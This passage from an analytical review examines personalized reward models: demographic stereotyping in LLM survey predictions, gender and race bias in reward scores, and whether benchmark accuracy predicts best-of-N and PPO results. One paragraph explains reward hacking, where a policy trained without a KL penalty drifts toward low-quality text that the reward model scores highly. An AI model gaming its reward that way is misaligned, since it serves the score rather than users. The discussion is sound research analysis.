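In the main test, where lower scores are better, the six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. A crude method scored 1.16 and 1.25 by drawing each answer at random from the real answers of people with the same attributes, ignoring any connection between answers. A statistical model that included the connections between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods had access to the real answers, which the language models did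 not, so they serve only as reference points. Larger models and longer answer histories helped in some cases, but no setting matched the statistical model.

When Llama 3.3 70B simulated respondents to the World Values Survey, each simulated person was fairly close to some real person, closer than real people usually are to one another. But many real people had no simulated person close to them, because the model produced mostly typical respondents and few unusual ones. A benchmark that takes its labels from such a population would have few labels that suit the retired network engineer.

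### "Alignment by Stereotyping"

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested directly whether a demographic profile moves predictions toward the individual or toward the group. They sampled 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions:

- **No profile.** The model answers from its own general perspective, so everyone gets the same predicted answers.
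- **Profile.** The model first reads the person's attributes, such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- **Dialogue.** The model instead reads a conversation about careers or investments that a simulated user with those attributes had with a chatbot.

The alignment score is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over people. Even without a profile, this correlation was between 0.34 and 0.60, because certain questions get higher answers from most people. A model can therefore score fairly well even if it gives the same answers for everyone.

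Their other main measure, the homogenization rate, counts the people whose predicted answers are closer than their real answers to the center of their demographic group. The center is the group's median answer to each question.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Closer to group center, profile | Closer to group center, dialogue | Attributes passing the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
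| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 3 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 6 of 6 |

(The permutation test covers only the profile condition.)

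Profiles raised the correlation for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. The two models with the poorest initial answers gained the most. However, up to 83.2% of people's predicted answers were closer to the group center than their real answers.

The human baseline, which replaces the model's prediction with the answers of another real person from the same group, is about 50%. It has to be close to 50% because if we pick two people from a group at random, either is equally likely to be nearer the center.

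The permutation test checks whether the pull toward the center depends on the person's actual group. For education, the researchers keep all the real and predicted answers but shuffle the education labels, so that the "university graduates" become an arbitrary mix of people. They then recompute the centers and the homogenization rate, and repeat this 10,000 times. If the rate with the true labels is higher than 95% of the shuffled rates, they count education as significant. The effect was significant for all six attributes in five models, with true rates on average 4.7 to 8.1 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

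This is good evidence that those five models responded to demographics, but it does not show how much of the pull is demographic. The center of an arbitrary mix of people is close to the center of the whole sample, so a model that gives middle-of-the-road answers will be close to both. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 69.4%, only 1.7 standard deviations above the shuffled average, so most of its pull was evidently toward people in general. A profile may simply prompt a model to answer like an ordinary person instead of a chatbot.

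### A good guess is near the center

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with group prototypes. The homogenization rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a predictor that knows only a person's group should answer near the center.

Suppose five people in a group answer a question on a scale of 1 to 10, and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A predictor given only the group cannot distinguish between them. If it predicts 5 for everyone, it is off by 1.6 points on average, and no other single prediction does better. Four of the five predictions are closer to the center than the person's real answer, so the predictor's homogenization rate is 80%.

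Now suppose the predictor tries to preserve the group's variety by giving each person an answer drawn at random from the five. Leaving out ties, its predictions are closer to the center exactly half the time, which matches the human baseline. But its average error rises to 2.24 points, and it is wrong about each person more often.

We should therefore expect a high rate from a sensible predictor that has only demographics to use. A high rate is weak evidence about whether the predictor would ignore better information if it had any.

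Zhong and colleagues reply that accuracy can't be driving the effect, since the profile lowered Qwen2.5-7B's correlation and its homogenization rate was still 69.4%. But a model can guess the group's typical answers poorly without any tendency to disregard individuals, and Qwen2.5-7B's pull was the least clearly demographic among the models above 50%.

The researchers also reported a less prominent result that is harder to explain away, the ratio of the distances between groups in the models' answers to those in the real data. A predictor that placed every group at its true center would get a ratio of 1. With profiles, five of the seven models exceeded 1, including three at around 1.4 and QwQ-32B at 1.77. These four models greatly exaggerated the differences between groups, which is stereotyping in the ordinary sense and reduces accuracy. GPT-5.1, at 0.95, did not do this, although its homogenization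 rate was among the highest.

### When the model gets more than a profile

Researchers have to give a model evidence about the person to test whether it will set aside group averages. The dialogue condition seems to be such a test. Homogenization fell in all seven models, from an average of 66.2% with profiles to 43.8% with dialogues. For GPT-5.1, the drop depended on the length of the dialogue. In the career conversations, its rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70%.

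However, the dialogues contain no evidence about the real person's values, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile and invented any other personal detail. The models moved away from the group center, but there is little sign that they moved toward the person. For the five models that profiles had helped, the correlation with people's real answers was lower with dialogues than with profiles. GPT-5.1's fell from 0.613 with profiles to 0.539 with career conversations and 0.574 with investment ones. These models may have been doing something closer to the random draw in the example.

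Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM. Predictions based on the conversation were farther from the group center than predictions based on a profile, and the difference was significant for three of four models. Using conversations from real people is an improvement, but the researchers again measured distance from the center rather than from the participant's own values, so the results can't show whether the predictions became more accurate.

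In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the profile together with short value statements taken from the person's own survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, even though such evidence might be expected to move predictions away from the group center. The researchers suggest that the statements worked as extra demographic clues, but they advise caution because they tested only one model and left the profile in, and because values are themselves correlated with demographics.

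A further reason is that the homogenization rate can stay the same even when predictions improve, as the five people illustrate. Suppose the predictor gets partial evidence that one person leans low and another leans high. It changes its guess from 5 to 3.5 for the person who answered 2, and from 5 to 6.5 for the person who answered 8. Its error for each of them falls from 3 points to 1.5, but both guesses are still closer to the center than the real answers, so the homogenization rate doesn't fall. A rate of 93.3% is therefore compatible with both a model that ignored the value statements and one that used them well. Measuring the distance between each prediction and the person's real answer, on questions that the statements did not draw on, would distinguish the two.

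### Stereotypes in reward models

All of these studies test survey answers or ratings of texts, not reward scores. A model could be wrong about a man's confidence in elections and still correctly predict whether he wants a short answer. There is less direct evidence on reward models.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of different demographic groups. How closely the percentages matched people's answers overall depended most on which reward model was used. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on US opinion questions. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

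Elle then tested whether adding a demographic description to the prompt, such as a statement that the user was born female, would move the scores toward that group's opinions. The scores barely moved, and in most cases the model matched the group better without the description. Ordinary reward models also get poor results from profiles elsewhere. Most of the data date from 2024, and the models are old by current standards.

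Other tests, such as the commonly used StereoSet, measure whether reward models favor stereotyped statements about people. Each StereoSet item offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that four of five leading reward models had average scores near zero, with at most a slight preference for the stereotype. These averages hide differences between kinds of stereotype. In a larger set of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotype in either category. For race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the anti-stereotype.

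These tests show that reward models have learned stereotypes about nurses or women. A model could apply these stereotypes to a user whose profile mentions nursing, but the tests don't show that this happens because they involve no user.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person, and kept the pairs where the difference should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model wrote responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent 8B reward model, scored every response under both versions of the prompt. The analysis uses only responses without gendered or racial words, so the response text was identical under both versions.

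The response scored higher under the male prompt 73.8% of the time and under the white prompt 69.0% of the time, by an average of about 0.24 points in both cases. These increases would not change the ranking of responses if every response received the same increase.

The bonus was unequal, however. When scored as answers to a man instead of a woman, responses written for the male prompt gained 0.379 points on average, while those written for the female prompt gained only 0.088. The change favored the response written for the man by 0.29 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two such responses were tied for a woman, the one written for the man would have a 57% chance of being preferred for a man. The corresponding shift for race is about 0.18 points, which would turn a tie into a 54% chance.

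The shift is modest, but it can change close rankings, and it occurs on prompts where the researchers wanted gender and race to make no difference. It supports an earlier paper that Demir and colleagues cite, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which found that reward models' preferences changed when a statement such as "I am a woman" preceded otherwise identical responses. Neither result shows what the users would have chosen. If men and women do prefer slightly different cooking instructions, some of the shift could be accurate on average, but it would still be a guess about an individual based on a single word.

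### When a guess from the group is right, and who pays for it

A group-level prediction can be accurate when the demographic attribute is strongly linked to the preference, as with votes. It can also be appropriate when the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, because ignoring the attribute would then be a mistake. Demir and colleagues label such prompts separately, including health questions where the person's sex affects the risk.

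For matters of taste, a demographic attribute changes the best guess only when the group's majority preference differs from that of people in general. Using the attribute then helps some members of the group and harms others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of all users prefer the terse list of commands, but 80% of 70-year-olds prefer the plain steps. A reward model with no profile ranks the terse list first, which is right for 20 of every 100 users aged 70. Given their age, it ranks the plain steps first, which is right for the other 80 but wrong for those 20.

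That is a large and real improvement, but the 20 people who preferred the terse list, including the retired network engineer, went from a correct ranking to an incorrect one. A benchmark would report a conditioning gain of 60 points for this age group without showing that the ranking got worse for every atypical member.

This is a reason to treat age as a first guess, not to ignore it. A simple calculation shows how quickly a model should abandon the guess. Suppose people pick the kind of answer they prefer 80% of the time, so someone who prefers terse lists is four times as likely to pick one as someone who prefers plain steps. From age alone, the odds that the engineer prefers terse lists are 1 to 4. They become even after he picks one terse list, 4 to 1 after two, and 16 to 1 after three, a probability of about 94%.

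So two or three past choices should be enough to outweigh even a fairly strong group tendency, if they involve the same kind of difference between answers. A model that still ranks the plain steps first after the engineer has chosen three terse answers is no longer making a reasonable guess. The small reward models that Wang and colleagues tested with reversed choices showed similar inertia, although they had no demographic information.

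## Whether benchmark scores predict better answers for the user

High pairwise accuracy is valuable only if it leads to better answers for users. Best-of-N selection and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are the two common ways to test this. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. PPO instead trains the language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

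A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can still choose a worse answer for the user. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, and the user gets the top-ranked one. If the model puts the worst answer first and orders the other 15 perfectly, the user gets the worst answer even though the model ranks 105 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%. A model that puts the best answer first and orders the rest at random gives the user a better result, but its accuracy is only about 56% on average. Real reward models are less extreme, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

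### Six reward models, sixteen candidates

Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to test whether accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts downstream results. Each pair in the benchmark has one answer that meets the asker's requirements and one that avoids them. A Qwen policy with half a billion parameters wrote 16 answers per question, and each reward model picked one. A larger Qwen model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the pick covered the asker's rubric aspects. In a separate test, the researchers trained the policy with PPO on each reward model's scores.

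| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (rank) | Best-of-16 score (rank) | PPO score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.2261 (1) | 0.3332 (1) |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.1871 (5) | 0.1419 (4) |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.1904 (3) | 0.1653 (3) |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.1895 (4) | 0.0933 (5) |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.1793 (6) | 0.0768 (6) |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.2193 (2) | 0.3287 (2) |

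(All figures are averages over the three subject areas. The policy scores 0.1363 without selection or training.)

Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n models and a rank difference d for each,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For best-of-16, the ranks differ by 3 for Skywork 8B, by 1 for InternLM 20B and by 4 for InternLM 1.8B. The ranks match for the other three models. The squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.257. For PPO, the sum is 22 and ρ is 0.371.

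With six models, ρ must reach about 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A random ordering of the models would give a ρ of at least 0.257 about a third of the time and at least 0.371 a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out InternLM 1.8B raises the best-of-16 correlation to 0.70, while leaving out InternLM 7B lowers it to −0.30. By subject area, the correlation is −0.49 for arts, 0.14 for lifestyle and 0.26 for society.

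InternLM 1.8B scored lowest on the benchmark, ranking its pairs only slightly better than guessing, but came second in both downstream tests. It was good at picking from the small policy's answers, which probably vary much more than the benchmark's, since a far stronger model wrote those with a 100-word limit. If InternLM 1.8B favors longer answers, for example, it may pick ones that mention more of the rubric aspects. Comparing the lengths of the selected answers would test this guess.

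The judge is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with human raters about which answer fits the aspects better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs are easy to tell apart. The best-of-16 scores of the four lowest-scoring models are close together, all between 0.179 and 0.190.

### Why another measure gives 0.92

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Their strongest result is a best-of-16 NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) of 0.918, where 1 is a perfect ranking. NDCG gives the most weight to the top of the list. Here, the model that came first downstream gets 63 points, and the others get 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, in order. The measure divides each model's points by log₂(1 + its position in the benchmark's ranking), adds the results, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking.

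A perfect ranking scores 94.6 points, 63 of them for placing the best model first. The benchmark correctly ranks InternLM 7B first and scores 86.8 points, or 86.8/94.6 = 0.918 of the maximum. It would still have scored 0.90 if it had ranked the other five models in the reverse of their correct order.

The high NDCG therefore mostly reflects one correct choice, ranking the best model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the collection built from recorded choices, score only 0.66 and 0.70, and scores that low are possible only if they rank a different model first. This single success still counts for something, because developers care most about finding the best reward model.

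To show that the rankings are reliable, the researchers report 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each model's accuracy in each subject area. These intervals are narrow because each rests on roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs. Adding pairs would measure the same six models more precisely, but it would not establish how benchmark accuracy relates to answer quality in other models. The intervals also leave part of the benchmark ranking unsettled, because those of neighboring models overlap in every subject area, except for the lowest-ranked model's.

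### PPO without a KL penalty

Two of the six policies were worse after PPO than before. Training with InternLM 20B as the reward model reduced the policy's score to 0.007 in arts and 0.009 in society, so its answers covered almost none of what the askers wanted. With Skywork 8B, the policy reached 0.361 in lifestyle but only 0.022 in society.

Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from its starting point:

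adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the log term equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ. Ma and colleagues set β to 0, which removes the penalty. The policy can then drift toward bad text that the reward model scores highly, a problem called reward hacking. Reward hacking could explain the collapsed scores, but so could a failed training run. The PPO ranking may therefore depend partly on how easily a policy can exploit each reward model, and a normal penalty could change the order.

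None of the six reward models received a user profile, as was also the case in the benchmark's headline results. So even a perfect correlation would not show that using profiles well helps a reward model produce better answers for individuals.

### Downstream tests with user information

Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM, their reward model that writes a rubric from a user's past choices, to train policies from an 8B Llama model with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers that the reward model has labelled chosen and rejected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers per prompt from the policy and favors those that score above the group's average. Three language models then rated the policies' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user.

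The original 8B policy scored 2.95, the DPO version 3.32 and the GRPO version 3.35. Two untrained models with 70 and 72 billion parameters scored 3.16 and 3.21. Training clearly improved the 8B policy's scores, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with a reward model that lacks user information. Training on almost any good reward could make answers better for everyone, and PRISM-X found that most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from people's pooled choices. The users also never saw the new answers, so the ratings are third-person labels.

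Seo and Lee ran a similar test of P-Check, which writes a checklist for each question. On BESPOKE, an 8B Llama policy wrote ten answers per question, and each of five personalized methods picked one. They compared the picks with human-annotated reference answers, using BESPOKE's own score and ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy on BESPOKE | BESPOKE score, best of 10 | ROUGE-L, best of 10 |
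|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 51.6 | 7.92 |
| P-Check | 75.5% | 59.8 | 9.43 |
| Judge trained on written reasons | 61.4% | 54.9 | 8.24 |
| VPL | 53.5% | 52.2 | 8.05 |
| PAL | 51.3% | 51.7 | 8.32 |
| SynthesizeMe | 50.5% or 54.7% | 52.1 | 7.99 |

(SynthesizeMe has one accuracy as a fine-tuned reward model and another as a judge.)

Accuracy predicts the BESPOKE score well here, with a rank correlation of 0.9 whichever SynthesizeMe figure is used, but with five models that falls just short of significance. The agreement is weaker for ROUGE-L, where PAL comes second despite near-chance accuracy. P-Check also did best when GPT-4o-mini wrote the ten answers and when the researchers trained the Llama policy with DPO.

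All the methods chose from ten answers, so the number of answers alone does not explain P-Check's lead. But three of the other methods did only slightly better than guessing on BESPOKE's pairs, which makes them weak baselines, and the test did not include a reward model without user information for comparison.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, a later study led by the same researcher as Personalized RewardBench, tested how well four general reward models choose among 64 candidate responses to each prompt. A 7B Qwen policy generated the candidates for nine data sets, including the three parts of LaMP-QA, and the reward models received the user's profile along with each candidate. To set an upper limit on the gain from selection, the researchers also picked the candidate whose wording was closest to a reference text by the user. The best reward model achieved at most 23% of that gain,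 and under 12% on eight of the nine data sets. On LaMP-QA, it never did better than taking a single response.

No reward model can fully reach the upper limit, because some of the 64 candidates will match the user's words by luck. ROUGE-L and a similar measure, BLEU, agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of cases. ROUGE-L is also doubtful for LaMP-QA, whose users wrote questions rather than answers. Still, a reward model fine-tuned for each data set did better than the general models on all nine, so the general models were missing something learnable. A tiny scoring network that takes the policy's internal representations of the question, profile and answer as input also beat all four general models on every data set.

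*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compares a separate reward model for each user with one trained on everybody's data, a comparison missing from the P-GenRM and P-Check tests. Among the trained models, across five text-generation tasks, only a per-user version that also estimates its own uncertainty kept improving as the number of candidates grew. An ordinary per-user model did not, so training on one person's data was not enough by itself.

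Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied reward-guided decoding in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. As the policy writes, this method adds a multiple of the reward to the policy's log-probability for each likely next token, so the reward model influences each word. The researchers measured how often the combined score ranks a user's chosen answer above the rejected one, and called this policy accuracy.

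On a data set of preferences between summaries, one method had a reward model accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, depending on policy size. Without a reward model, the policies scored 62% to 65%. Another method, LoRE, lost little accuracy, with 82.6% for the reward model and about 81% for the policy. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the two kinds of accuracy. The study compares only a handful of methods, so these correlations are imprecise too, but the drop from 76.8% to near chance is too large to dismiss.

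Rezk and colleagues also had policies write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the real titles. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality. With a 7B policy, putting relevant examples of the researcher's past preferences in the prompt beat the best reward-based method by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Some of that advantage may come from the examples showing the policy what academic titles look like.

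### One ranking for everyone

The downstream scores in these studies are averages over users, so a reward model could raise the average while making some people's answers worse. Rankings of the language models themselves have the same problem. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the overall one.

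The researchers rated models with both Elo, which updates a model's rating after every vote, and Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

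People probably differ in which model suits them, but these figures are likely to exaggerate how much. Each vote compares two of the 20 models, so a user with 25 votes has judged each model only 2.5 times on average. One unrepresentative answer can move a model several places in that user's ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but noise could also explain why the same votes give 0.43 with one method and 0.04 with the other.

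Noise in each user's ranking could explain why the average correlation is only 0.43, even if every user truly agreed with the overall ranking. By a rough calculation, this would happen if two separate sets of votes from the same user produced rankings that correlated at about 0.19 (0.43²). Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show whether the rankings are that unreliable. The confidence interval for the average, 0.39 to 0.48, does not address this because it covers variation between users, not the noise in each user's ranking.

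Better evidence for real differences comes from predicting each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of their prompts. This reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone. However, the test had only 18 users, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction models based on its results on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.
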